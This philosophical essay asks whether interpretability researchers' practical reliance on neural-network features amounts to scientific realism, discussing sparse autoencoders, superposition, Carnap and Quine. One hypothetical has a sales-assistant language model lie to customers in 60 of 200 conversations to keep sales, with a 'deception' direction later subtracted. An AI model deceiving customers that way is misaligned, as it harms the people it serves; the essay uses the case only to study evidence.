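# Is a practical commitment to a neural network's internal features a form of realism?

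## What is a learned feature, and what does a scientific realist believe?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, often billions, which are set by a training procedure rather than by hand. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies the insides of trained networks to explain what they do. Its practitioners describe networks largely in terms of features, which are internal units that they take to represent something (a colour, a language, the tone of a sentence) and to play a part in the network's computation. Scientific realism, a much older subject, is the position in the philosophy of science that our best theories give us knowledge of the world, including the parts nobody can see. The two subjects meet because interpretability researchers often treat features as real, with more confidence than they have in any theory of what features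 are.

### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called the activation for that input, and passes it to the next layer. One can picture a list of *d* numbers as a point in a *d*-dimensional space, called the activation space. A direction is a fixed vector in that space. To take the dot product of an activation and a direction, one multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. The dot product measures how far the activation extends along that direction. In the simplest usage, a neuron is a single entry in the list, so its direction runs along one of the axes.

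The axes do not always matter. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that in some parts of a network, one could apply an arbitrary linear transformation, reverse it in the next weights, and end up with an identical model. In other parts, the network applies an operation to each entry separately, which makes the individual axes special. Where the axes are not special, there is no reason to expect a single neuron to mean anything, and researchers have to look for interesting directions by other means.

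One such means is the probe. Researchers collect activations for inputs whose labels they already know, such as sentences with a positive or negative tone, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activation alone. If the classifier is linear, its weights pick out a direction. A successful probe shows that someone can recover the information from the activation, but not that the network uses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an example from BERT, an older language model. A linear probe could identify a word's part of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97 per cent accuracy. Yet when other researchers removed the information that such probes use, BERT's performance at modelling language barely changed, so the network apparently made little use of that information.

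Steering changes a network's activations instead of only reading them. While the model runs, researchers add or subtract a multiple of some direction and observe how the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a direction that moves a language model towards or away from refusing requests. The survey cautions that although the direction works as a control, the network may also encode refusal in other layers and in other shapes that nobody has found, so finding one working direction does not show that it is *the* representation of refusal.

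### Features as directions, and more of them than dimensions

Why look for directions at all? The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store concepts as directions, and that an activation is roughly a sum of the directions for whatever is present in the input:

*h* ≈ *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + … + *x*ₙ*w*ₙ

Here *h* is the activation, each *w* is the direction of one feature, and each *x* is how strongly that feature is present. The hypothesis concerns only this final sum. Working out whether a text is sarcastic may take many layers of nonlinear computation, but under the hypothesis the network then represents the result as an amount along a fixed direction. Elhage and colleagues find this plausible partly because most of a network's arithmetic is linear, which makes a direction a natural format for the result.

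In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are directions, from a strong version, that all of them are. They count the success of probes and steering as support for the weak version, and they report work showing that the strong version is false for some models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes exceptions in which a quantity varies along a curved surface in activation space or a concept takes up several dimensions at once. It leaves open how common either is.

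In a space of *d* dimensions, at most *d* directions can all be at right angles to one another, but a language model presumably has to represent far more than *d* features. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks do this by using directions that are *almost* at right angles. A high-dimensional space has room for many more of these, but the overlap between them causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, several others appear slightly present too.

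*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in a plane. Let red be the direction (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), three arrows spread evenly around a circle. Pure red is the point (1, 0). Its dot product with the red direction is 1, and with each of the other two it is −0.5. Many networks set negative numbers to zero after a step like this, and doing so here recovers the input exactly, with red 1, green 0 and blue 0. Red and green together make the point (0.5, 0.87). The same procedure now returns red 0.5, green 0.5 and blue 0, which are the right two colours at half their correct amounts.

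The scheme fails when all three colours are present. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) both map to the point (1/3, 0), so no later layer could distinguish them. White, with all three colours at full strength, maps to the origin, as black does. But if no more than two of the colours ever occur together, each point has only one possible reading. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, which means that most features must be absent on any given input.

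Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They made artificial data with five features of unequal importance, and trained a tiny network to compress them into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were often present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it represented more than two, with some interference between them. Across their toy models, the learned directions formed opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Because the experimenters had put the features into the data themselves, they could say the sparse structure was the network's "ground truth" and not just a convenient description. They also said it was very unclear how much of this generalises to real networks.

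Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. The usual evidence for it is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can also appear in a network with enough neurons for all its features, so the evidence fits other explanations. Together, the linear representation hypothesis and the superposition hypothesis form an encoding theory, an account of how networks store information. Most current talk of features relies on this theory, but neither hypothesis is settled.

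### The sparse autoencoder

Probes find only what someone has thought to look for. If superposition is right, one would rather recover the whole stock of directions without a list of concepts prepared in advance, and the main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a list *z* of *m* coefficients, where *m* is usually several times *d*. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

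*ĥ* = *b* + *Dz*

The columns of *D* are the learned directions, often called the dictionary, and *b* is a constant offset. Following the notation of Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, with the commonest choice of penalty, training looks for the encoder and dictionary that make this quantity as small as possible on average over many activations:

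‖*h* − (*b* + *Dz*)‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₘ|)

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction. The sum of coefficients penalises using many columns of *D* or large amounts of them, and λ sets the weight of this second penalty relative to the first. Designers usually fix the length of every column at one, since otherwise the SAE could shrink its coefficients and lengthen its columns to match, which would lower the penalty without making it any sparser. Some newer variants drop the coefficient penalty and keep only the *k* largest coefficients.

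The colours show what this does. Suppose the dictionary holds the red, green and blue directions and the offset is zero. The activation (0.5, 0.87) then comes out as *z* = (1, 1, 0), "red and green", with no reconstruction error and a penalty of 2λ. To steer with the dictionary, one changes a coefficient and adds only the resulting difference to the original activation:

*h*′ = *h* + *D*(*z*′ − *z*)

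Setting green to zero moves the activation to (1, 0), pure red. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend the edit in this form because it leaves in place whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Otherwise, the experimenter could mistake damage from a bad reconstruction for the effect of the feature.

If the dictionary gains a fourth column, (0.5, 0.87), called yellow, it can reconstruct the same activation as one unit of yellow, again with no error, and the penalty falls to λ. Training will favour the yellow entry wherever red and green occur together, even though whoever made the data used only red, green and blue. The objective rewards reconstructing activations from few parts, which, as Lamsiyah and colleagues insist, differs from recovering the variables that generated them. With a real language model, nobody has the true list of variables to check against.

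An SAE produces a dictionary of unlabelled vectors. Researchers, or another language model, look at the texts on which each entry is most active and propose a label. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applies this method to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with a dictionary of about a million entries. For 82 per cent of the sampled entries, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the entry, so the SAE was not just rediscovering neurons. A random sample of 100 entries was also markedly easier to interpret than a random sample of 100 neurons.

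The method also leaves out much of the information in the activations. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4 in which researchers replaced the activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### What the word "feature" names

Joshi and colleagues list four objects that interpretability researchers now call features: single neurons, directions in activation space, entries in an SAE's dictionary, and the nodes of a circuit, which is a part of the network's computation that researchers think produces some behaviour. These objects can differ even when they share a label. For example, a probe and an SAE may yield different vectors that are both labelled "refusal". Some authors therefore call the dictionary entry a "latent" and reserve "feature" for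 whatever in the network the entry is supposed to match.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, find a different confusion, between what philosophers call the vehicle and the content of a representation. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, such as a direction, and the content is what it represents, such as a curve in a photograph. People use the word "feature" for both. They disagree about whether a network has an internal part whose function is to register curves, not about whether photographs contain them. An argument about whether features are real can't be resolved if one side means the curve and the other means the direction.

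Definitions also differ in how strong they are. Joshi and colleagues call any subspace of a representation space a feature, so features in this sense exist trivially. Whether a feature means anything must then be tested by experiment. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to it, so calling a direction a feature is already a testable claim. Elhage and colleagues had in mind the properties that would each get a dedicated neuron if the network were large enough, but they warned against settling on any definition too early. Sharkey and colleagues think that no one has yet found a satisfactory formal definition, but that even a confused concept can be useful in practice.

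That last remark is reasonable advice for working researchers, but it doesn't help answer the philosophical question. Realism about features is interesting only if we define a feature fairly strictly, as a unit inside the network, usually a direction, that stands for something and that the network itself uses.

### What a scientific realist believes

Philosophers define scientific realism in many ways (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Scientific Realism*), but the definitions share a positive attitude toward what our best theories claim about both observable and unobservable things. In this debate, "observable" means that people can perceive something with their unaided senses under favourable conditions, so planets are observable but protons are not.

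Features count as unobservable, even though anyone with access to a model can read its activations more precisely than a physicist can measure a proton. Researchers can't tell from the activations alone that one direction among infinitely many represents refusal. They have to infer it from experiments, and a realist and a sceptic would argue about that inference.

Realism involves three commitments. The metaphysical one is that the world science investigates exists independently of anyone's mind. This can apply to things people build, including neural networks. A realist will say that a network's internal organisation is what it is whether or not anybody ever trains an SAE on it. The commitment also allows for convention in how scientists sort things into kinds. Some realists hold that the properties exist independently of us but that researchers choose how to group them.

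The semantic commitment is to take theoretical claims literally, so "This model has a refusal feature" is true or false as it stands. Instrumentalists, an older school, treated statements about unobservable things as tools for predicting observations, with no literal meaning of their own. An instrumentalist about features would read the claim about a refusal feature as shorthand for predictions about when the model will refuse and how an experimenter can change that.

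The third commitment, the epistemological one, is that such claims, read literally, amount to knowledge. Someone can accept the other two without accepting this one. A cautious interpretability researcher might agree that the network has a definite internal organisation and that the sentence about the refusal feature is literally true or false, but still hold that the experiments done so far do not show which.

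Most realists qualify the general recipe. They accept that they might be wrong about any particular theory, and they restrict their belief to mature theories, often requiring successful predictions of something new. Since even good theories are probably false in some detail, they claim only that these theories are approximately true. Many believe only selected parts of a theory. Entity realists believe in the unobservable things that scientists can manipulate well enough to produce other effects, but are sceptical of much of the theory describing them. Structural realists believe in the relations that a successful theory describes, but doubt its account of the nature of the things related. Some structural realists deny that such things exist at all at the fundamental level.

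The main argument for realism is that it explains why science succeeds. Our best theories predict with great accuracy and let people intervene in the world with great precision. We would expect this if the theories were at least approximately true, but it would be an astonishing coincidence if they were far from the truth. Philosophers call this the no-miracles argument, after Hilary Putnam's remark that every philosophy except realism makes the success of science a miracle.

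The best-known argument against scientific realism is the pessimistic induction. Scientists have discarded most of their past theories, including many that worked well in their day, and later concluded that some of the central things in those theories, such as the ether that was supposed to carry light, do not exist. On this argument, we should expect future scientists to discard today's theories too, and perhaps the entities in them. The usual reference is Larry Laudan's 1981 paper.

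### The question

Interpretability researchers use features to predict and steer networks, and many treat features as real on that basis. They leave open whether the encoding theory is right, and whether a network's internal states add up to an accurate picture of the world. The question is whether a person can consistently hold all of these positions and, if so, whether doing so is a form of realism. The form matters, because entity realists are more confident in the entities than in the theory about them, while structural realists nearly reverse this and are more confident in the structure that the theory describes than in the entities. A researcher who is sure that there is a refusal direction, but unsure whether superposition is true, seems to be an entity realist and would need quite different reasons to count as a structural realist.

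## Which claims are believed and which are left open?

Suppose engineers train a network to forecast where Mars will appear in the night sky, using only dates and past positions. An astronomer finds a quantity inside the trained network that behaves exactly like the epicycle in Ptolemy's astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, Mars moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves on a larger circle around a stationary Earth. The real sky contains no epicycles. Can the astronomer still say that the network has an epicycle feature?

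The arithmetic of this invented case is simple. Let θ be the angle of the epicycle's centre as seen from the Earth, and φ the angle of Mars on the epicycle, both measured against the stars. If the small circle has radius 1 and the large one has radius 1.52, Mars is at the point

*x* = 1.52 cos θ + cos φ,  *y* = 1.52 sin θ + sin φ

and the network's forecast is the direction of that point. θ completes a turn in 687 days and φ in 365. When θ is 0° and φ is 90°, the point is (1.52, 1), which lies in the direction 33°. If the astronomer overwrites φ with 270° and changes nothing else, the point becomes (1.52, −1) and the forecast jumps to −33°.

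There are three things the astronomer might believe or doubt:

1. The existence claim: the network contains a quantity that tracks φ, and it uses that quantity to make its forecasts.
2. The encoding theory: networks in general store such quantities in a certain way, for example as directions that share dimensions.
3. The world-picture: Mars really moves as the network's internal states, taken together, depict it.

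The overwriting experiment is good evidence for the existence claim, but hardly any for or against the encoding theory. An angle is awkward to store as an amount along a single direction, because 359° and 1° are close together on a circle but far apart as amounts. The network might instead use a ring in a plane, with cos φ along one direction and sin φ along another, or some arrangement that nobody has thought of. The astronomer only needs to be able to find and change the value. The world-picture is false, but the existence claim can still be true, because a network can compute with a false theory of the planets.

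An anthropologist can report that the people of a village believe witches spoil the milk without believing in witches herself. Her report is true if the villagers hold that belief, and the belief may explain why they avoid a certain house after dark. The fact that there are no witches is no reason to deny that the villagers believe in them.

Standard tests for representation allow for such errors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt three conditions from the philosopher Harding. An activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the network uses that information in its task, and if an experimenter can make the network misrepresent the property by transplanting the activation from another input. The third condition concerns single inputs that the network mistakes for something else.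 The Mars network's error extends to every date, because the epicycle does not exist. Still, the astronomer can calculate φ from Ptolemy's tables for every date and test all three conditions against the calculated values, without assuming that anything in the sky moves in a small circle.

### Vehicle, content and the interpreter's words

The anthropologist has an advantage over the astronomer because the villagers have a word for witches and can say what they mean by it, whereas the astronomer supplied the word "epicycle". The distinction between vehicle and content shows why this matters. The existence claim concerns one vehicle, the encoding theory concerns vehicles in general, and the world-picture concerns whether the contents are true. But the phrase "epicycle feature" identifies a vehicle by its content. Anyone who uses it asserts both that the network has a certain working part and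 that this part stands for an epicycle, and the second assertion could be false even if the first is true.

*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post addressed to interpretability researchers, recommends asking separately what a network represents and which parts of it do the representing. The Mars network shows that the first question can be hard to answer. In modern astronomy, Mars's position relative to the Earth is its position relative to the Sun minus the Earth's position relative to the Sun. If the orbits are circular, this subtraction gives exactly the two equations above, but θ is now the angle of Mars around the Sun, and φ is the angle of the Earth around the Sun plus half a turn. The part of the network that tracks φ could therefore stand for Mars's place on an epicycle or the Earth's place on its orbit. Its value on every date is the same under both interpretations,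 so correlating it with dates and positions cannot decide between them.

Williams and colleagues list several things that might fix a vehicle's content, including its relations to inputs, outputs, training examples and other vehicles. The relations to other vehicles could help here. Suppose the network also forecasts Jupiter, Saturn and the Sun. Ptolemy gave each planet its own epicycle, while a Sun-centred calculation uses the same value for the Earth's position in every forecast. If overwriting φ changes only the forecast for Mars, the epicycle reading is better. If it shifts all the forecasts together, by the amounts that a displaced Earth would produce, φ is acting as the Earth's position. The astronomer needs the concepts of epicycle and orbit to think of this test, but the result may contradict whichever reading the astronomer preferred. If the network forecasts only Mars, there may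 be no fact about whether φ stands for the epicycle or the Earth's position.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that even a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which returns unlabelled vectors, does not pick out features independently of human concepts, because whoever trains it has already assumed that features are linear and sparse. Choosing a particular design adds another assumption. For example, an SAE that keeps only the largest coefficients suits a network in which a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that some such assumptions are unavoidable, since in general we cannot recover the variables underlying data without assuming something about its structure.

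They also distinguish model theory from domain theory. Model theory concerns how neural networks learn, generalise and store information. Domain theory concerns whatever the network is about, such as the biology of proteins for a protein model. They say that all interpretability needs model theory, but that interpreting a protein model should need only minimal knowledge of proteins. On this account, an interpreter needs ideas about networks to find a vehicle, but few ideas about its subject matter. Most domain concepts come in later, when the interpreter labels the vehicle.

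Labels are easy to produce. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), a system of GPT-5 agents wrote biological descriptions for all 16,384 features of an SAE for the protein model ESMC. *RumiFold* (2026) used a fixed rule to compare the features of a dictionary of the same size, trained on a different protein model, with more than 9,000 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. The rule labelled 13.7 per cent of the features, against 1.1 per cent for an untrained dictionary, which is good evidence that the labelled features are not chance matches. The remaining 86 per cent may track nothing of biological interest or something biologists have not named, and comparing them with existing names cannot show which. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes whether a feature is interpretable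 from whether its description is good, and proposes a test of features that requires neither an explanation nor a predefined label.

### Does a feature have its meaning on its own?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that each feature has its own content, which a good experiment might identify. Holists about meaning would object that an expression's meaning depends partly on its relations to other expressions. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) argues that language models fit this view and that the discovery of SAE features does not overturn it.

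The case for holism starts from how these models store words. Each word has a vector, and words with similar meanings lie close together. Meaning depends on the network of similarities among words, and the position of a single vector matters little. Two models can place "king" at quite different points, in spaces with different numbers of dimensions, and still capture the same meaning if the word has the same neighbours in both.

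SAE features appear to offer an alternative, on which the vector for "king" may be a sum of *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, and the word gets its meaning from these parts, regardless of its neighbours. One argument for this is that an SAE rebuilds activations by adding features together, so the features must be what the activations are made of. Grindrod replies with an analogy. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be duplicates, and we could rebuild many words from a smaller stock of strips. The strips would be parts of the printed words but not of their meanings, so successful reconstruction by itself shows nothing about meaning. The analogy is imperfect, because the strips make no sense individually and many features do, and Grindrod accepts that this difference favours the compositional view.

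Grindrod therefore looks at what the features are like. In a sentence from *Moby-Dick* about growing grim about the mouth, four features of a small language model contribute noticeably to the word "growing". One responds to forms of the word "grow" and is active at 45 per cent of its maximum. The other three are active at 8 to 15 per cent of theirs and respond roughly to words ending in "-ing", first-person passages and verbs of bodily action. Nearly all the meaning is in a feature that is close to being the word itself. A random sample from a larger model, Gemma 2, includes features for salt, air conditioning and the regulations that govern pilots, which hardly seem like elements from which other meanings are built.

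The training objective makes this worse. If a dictionary has one entry for women's names and another for the name "Lily", both are active whenever "Lily" appears. The SAE can activate one fewer entry by turning the general one into "women's names other than Lily", a category that no theory of meaning would include. Newer designs that train some entries to be general reduce the problem, but Grindrod finds little sign of basic meanings in their dictionaries either. He concludes that features are units on a par with words. Like words, features lie closer together when they are similar in meaning, so they can belong to the same network of similarities as words.

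This argument affects belief in a feature's content but not belief in its vehicle, the direction that carries the content. A direction may have its own effect on the output even if what it represents depends on many other features, just as a chess piece is a separate piece of wood although it is a bishop only within the game. The argument does make labels more approximate. If a feature's content depends on its place among the network's other features, then the label "epicycle" is a translation from the network's concepts into ours, and it may be a rough one.

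Grindrod also acknowledges limits to the holist argument. It describes the picture of meaning built into language models, and Grindrod does not claim that this picture is true of human language. The argument also requires features to be countable, because a network of similarities must have separate nodes, but directions are continuous, and between any two there is always a third. Grindrod replies that we would not expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning*. This is plausible for that pair, but it is an intuition about meanings, and nobody has shown that it holds for networks. The reply is weaker still for quantities such as φ, where every value between two others is meaningful.

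### Leaving the encoding theory open

The strong feature hypothesis, the most ambitious form of the encoding theory, holds that every variable a network uses is a direction, and that every such direction has one meaning, which a person could grasp without studying the rest of the network. If it were true, a large enough dictionary would describe the whole network, and an inspector could declare the network safe after reading the dictionary and finding nothing dangerous.

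Either idea could be false while the other is true. A network that adds 47 and 38 may store a carried 1. The network uses the carried 1, and could well represent it as a direction, but it appears in neither the question nor the answer. Someone who reads the texts on which that direction is most active might never work out what it is for. The carried 1 would then be a real variable, stored as the linear representation hypothesis predicts, but no one could tell what it means by examining it in isolation.

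A network may also do something reliably without any internal quantity that represents what it is doing. A sieve, for example, separates stones larger than two centimetres from smaller ones, although no part of it registers a stone's size. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that representation, where it exists, takes several forms. Some content belongs to a network's weights and some to the activations that pass through it. In transformers, the design behind most language models, directions carry some content, and distances between activations, which attention heads can compute and use, carry other content. An SAE that lists the directions present in one activation at a time would have no entry for such a distance.

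Williams and colleagues question the assumption that there is a single correct list of a network's features. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of these is the body's true decomposition. Networks may likewise have several good decompositions, each suited to a different purpose. Features could still be real in that case, just as hearts are real even though they are made of cells, but a second, different dictionary would not automatically be evidence against the first.

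All of these are reasons to doubt that the dictionary is complete. They would matter much more to the inspector, who needs to know that nothing is missing from it, than to a researcher who says only that this model has a refusal direction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that we should be "realists about features, as variables of computation", but they leave open whether networks store those variables in the way SAEs presuppose.

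How much belief in a feature depends on the encoding theory varies with how the feature was found. The astronomer has changed φ and seen the forecast change with it, and would keep that evidence if superposition turned out to be false. But the main reason to believe in an SAE entry that nobody has tested in any other way is that a method built on sparsity and linearity produced it. If those assumptions are wrong for the network in question, the entry may be a by-product of the method. This is a real concern because SAEs do not always return the same dictionary when researchers retrain them. A researcher who relies on untested entries therefore relies on the encoding theory too, even if they say they leave it open.

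### Features offered as discoveries about biology

Features are hardest to keep separate from the world-picture when researchers want the world-picture to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that interpreting scientific models will teach us new domain theory, so that biologists could learn about proteins by studying what a protein model has learned. But finding φ in the Mars network would not show that epicycles are real. Anyone who offers a feature as a discovery about nature therefore needs evidence from outside the network.

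Much of the work so far compares features with what biologists already know. Goodfire, an interpretability company, worked with the Arc Institute to train an SAE on Evo 2, a model of DNA, and checked many of the features against established biological concepts. Agreement supports the labels, but biologists learn nothing new about DNA from it. Other work uses features to find gaps in databases. *InterPLM* (2024) used them to look for missing annotations of proteins, and Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, identified at least 491 missing entries in CATH, a classification of protein structures. Researchers can check such proposals by comparing the proteins' shapes. The proposals are new facts about particular proteins, though the categories were already known.

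Even a well-matched label can overstate what a feature detects. One Evo 2 feature responds to prophages, stretches of viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested this feature independently. In some genomes it was active just where it should be, and in others it was noisy or responded to something else. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, a little below the 0.680 of a classifier built on the same model. The feature evidently carries information about prophages, but it is somewhat less specific to them than the name "prophage feature" implies.

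Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, examines Pleiades, a model that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA and its methylation, the chemical marks that help regulate genes. Prima Mente had used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood of 81 people, about half of them patients. Goodfire trained an SAE on the model's last layer and traced most of the classifier's performance to nine features, all strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length.

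They then set the network aside and computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome. Of the resulting 2,478 candidates, they kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in the training data. They built a simple statistical classifier from these and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. Its score, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, was 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Similar classifiers based on methylation and on the cell types that the DNA came from scored 0.55 and 0.54. Combining all three kinds of measure gave 0.84. The final classifier did no better than guessing on data from people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests but does not prove that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's.

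This is outside evidence, but it comes from only 25 people. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.56 to 0.95 for the fragment-length classifier and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation. These intervals overlap too much to establish that fragment length is the better predictor. The test does give some reason to think that fragment length carries information about Alzheimer's beyond the original group of patients. Goodfire acknowledges that the features might reflect either the biology of the disease or an artefact of data collection, and that only laboratory work could establish a mechanism.

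The three claims can be judged separately here, much as they could for Mars. The claim that Pleiades represents fragment length is well supported, because anyone can measure a fragment's length directly and compare it with the activations. The encoding is less tidy, because the activations for different lengths lie along a U-shaped curve and nine SAE entries cover what seems to be a single quantity. Whether fragment length is related to Alzheimer's has to be settled with data from patients. The simple classifier takes no features as input, so its result would stand even if all nine entries proved to be by-products of the SAE. If larger studies find no link with the disease, Pleiades will still represent fragment length, just as the Mars network still computes with φ.

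## Is a practical reason to use an ontology also a reason to believe it?

A network can contain a feature even if the encoding theory is wrong and the network's world-picture is false. But we still need a reason to think that it does contain one. Suppose a company tests its sales assistant, a language model, on 200 conversations in which an honest answer would lose a sale, and the model lies in 60. Researchers find a direction that is strongly active during the lies, subtract it while the model runs, and repeat the test. The model now lies in 8 conversations, and the researchers report that it has a feature for deception. When a colleague asks why anyone should believe that, they answer that thinking about the model in this way works.

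The researchers' answer could be a practical reason, since the company wants fewer lies and they achieved this by treating the direction as a feature. It could also be an evidential reason, since we would expect the lies to fall if the network used that direction to produce them. The two reasons are easy to confuse because they come from the same experiment.

### A benefit is not evidence

If each lie costs the company £1,000 in refunds, subtracting the direction saves £52,000 over 200 such conversations. If refunds doubled, the saving would double too, which would give the company a stronger reason to keep using the feature but no more reason to think that the feature exists.

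For that, what matters is how likely the result was with the feature and without it. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the network uses this direction to produce lies, and *E* the drop from 60 lies to 8. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of *H* after the experiment is

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H*) P(*E* | *H*) / [P(*H*) P(*E* | *H*) + P(not-*H*) P(*E* | not-*H*)]

A cautious researcher might initially give *H* a probability of 10 per cent, and think that so large a drop had a 60 per cent chance if *H* is true and a 5 per cent chance if it is false. Observing the drop then raises the probability of *H* to 57 per cent. But suppose that subtracting almost any vector of the same length makes the model so terse that it rarely says anything false. The drop was then just as likely without the feature, and the researcher should stay at 10 per cent. The company saves £52,000 in either case, and the calculation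 of *H*'s probability does not include that saving.

Bas van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, makes the same point with the example of someone who believes in angels only because the idea is comforting. The comfort does not make angels any more likely to exist, and the believer must realise this. Unlike the comfort, which comes from believing, the company's savings come from using the direction, so nobody there has to believe in the feature to get them.

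Simplicity and explanatory power are harder to classify as practical reasons or evidence than comfort or money are. Van Fraassen groups them with comfort as practical reasons. He thinks they are good reasons to make a theory part of science but don't make it more likely to be true. Many realists think they do make it more likely to be true. In *Arguing for the Natural Ontological Attitude*, Rouse reports the philosopher Arthur Fine's view that this disagreement is the central issue between realists and instrumentalists. According to Rouse, Fine also holds that realists beg the question when they argue that realism is the best explanation of scientific success, because the argument assumes that good explanations tend to be true.

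Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give some reason for caution here. In the earlier example of colours stored in a plane, adding a "yellow" entry to the dictionary made the description of the activations sparser, even though whoever made the data used only red, green and blue. A realist can reply that the simplest theory of the whole process would not need yellow. Even so, the example shows that simplicity by one measure can lead someone away from the variables they are looking for.

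### Carnap and the choice of a language

Rudolf Carnap wrote *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950) for people who were uneasy about abstract things such as numbers and properties but needed them for their work. He compared a physicist in this position to a man whose weekday conduct conflicts with the principles he professes on Sundays. An interpretability researcher who talks about features at work but denies believing in them when a philosopher asks is in much the same position.

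Carnap argued that to speak about a new kind of thing, we construct a linguistic framework with a general term for the kind, variables that range over its members, and rules for testing statements about them. We ask internal questions within the framework, such as whether there is a piece of paper on the desk or whether unicorns are real. External questions are about whether the whole system of entities is real. Carnap thought that people who ask such questions misunderstand them, because to be real in the scientific sense is to be an element of the system, so the word "real" doesn't apply to the system itself. The only sensible question left is whether to adopt the language, a decision that can be more or less expedient but not true or false. For example, everyday talk of physical things works very well, but Carnap thought this does not confirm that the world of things is real and only "makes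 it advisable to accept the thing language".

A framework for features might count a direction as a feature for *X* if its activity predicts *X* in new text and changing that activity changes how the network handles *X*. Carnap found three possible meanings in the question "Are there really space-time points?", and "Are there really features?" has the same three. Someone might be asking whether anything satisfies the rule, whether we should adopt this way of talking, or how fruitful adopting it would be. The third question is factual, but its answer is a matter of degree, so "real or not?" is a poor way to put it.

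"This model has a feature for deception" is an internal assertion. Carnap insisted that anyone who makes an internal assertion, such as that there are electrons, must provide evidence for it, so a researcher who cites him to excuse a lack of evidence for a particular feature has misread him. The usefulness of feature language justifies asking whether this model has a deception feature, but it does not help answer the question. On Carnap's view, someone who says the model has one is committed to a direction in the model meeting the conditions for that feature, but not to features being real in some further sense.

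### Quine's reply

W. V. Quine accepted that practical considerations guide our choice of ontology, but he rejected Carnap's boundary between making that choice and discovering what exists. In *On Carnap's Views on Ontology* (1951), he argued first that the boundary depends on notation. If a language reserves special variables for numbers, the question "Are there numbers?" is about whether a whole category has any members. If the same variables also range over other things, the question is whether any of the things they range over are numbers, which has the same form as the question of whether any swans are black. We can switch between the two notations at will, so the choice of notation cannot determine whether answering the question is a decision or a discovery.

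A similar problem arises in interpretability. The claim "there are features" is trivially true under Joshi and colleagues' broad definition of a feature, but it is an experimental finding under Barez and colleagues' stricter one.

Philosophers still disagree about how damaging this argument is. *Carnap's internal and external questions* (Bird 2003) argues that Quine's criticisms leave Carnap's central points untouched. *Carnap and Quine on Ontology and Categories* (Morris 2023) argues that Quine read Carnap's external questions correctly but was wrong to treat the internal answers to questions about whole categories as trivial. The stricter definition of a feature supports Morris on this point, because experiments could show that nothing meets that definition.

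Quine made a deeper objection in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He denied that anyone had drawn a clear boundary between statements that are true because of what words mean and statements that are true because of how things are. He argued that our statements face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". When a prediction fails, we have to revise something, but we have a good deal of choice about what.

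Suppose researchers define a feature as a direction, and then find a quantity that the network stores around a ring, as it might store an angle. They could conclude that some features are not directions, or they could keep the definition and describe the ring as a combination of two features. The same finding prompts both responses, and the researchers would choose between them on the same grounds, such as which gives the simpler theory, even though the first sounds like learning a fact and the second like a decision about words.

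Quine concluded that ontological questions are on a par with questions of natural science. He held that physical objects are posits, as Homer's gods are. But he believed in physical objects and not in the gods, because physical objects had proved better at bringing order to experience, and he considered it "a scientific error to believe otherwise". So he agreed with Carnap that we choose an ontology for its convenience, provided that we say the same of every scientific hypothesis, and he counted the result as belief.

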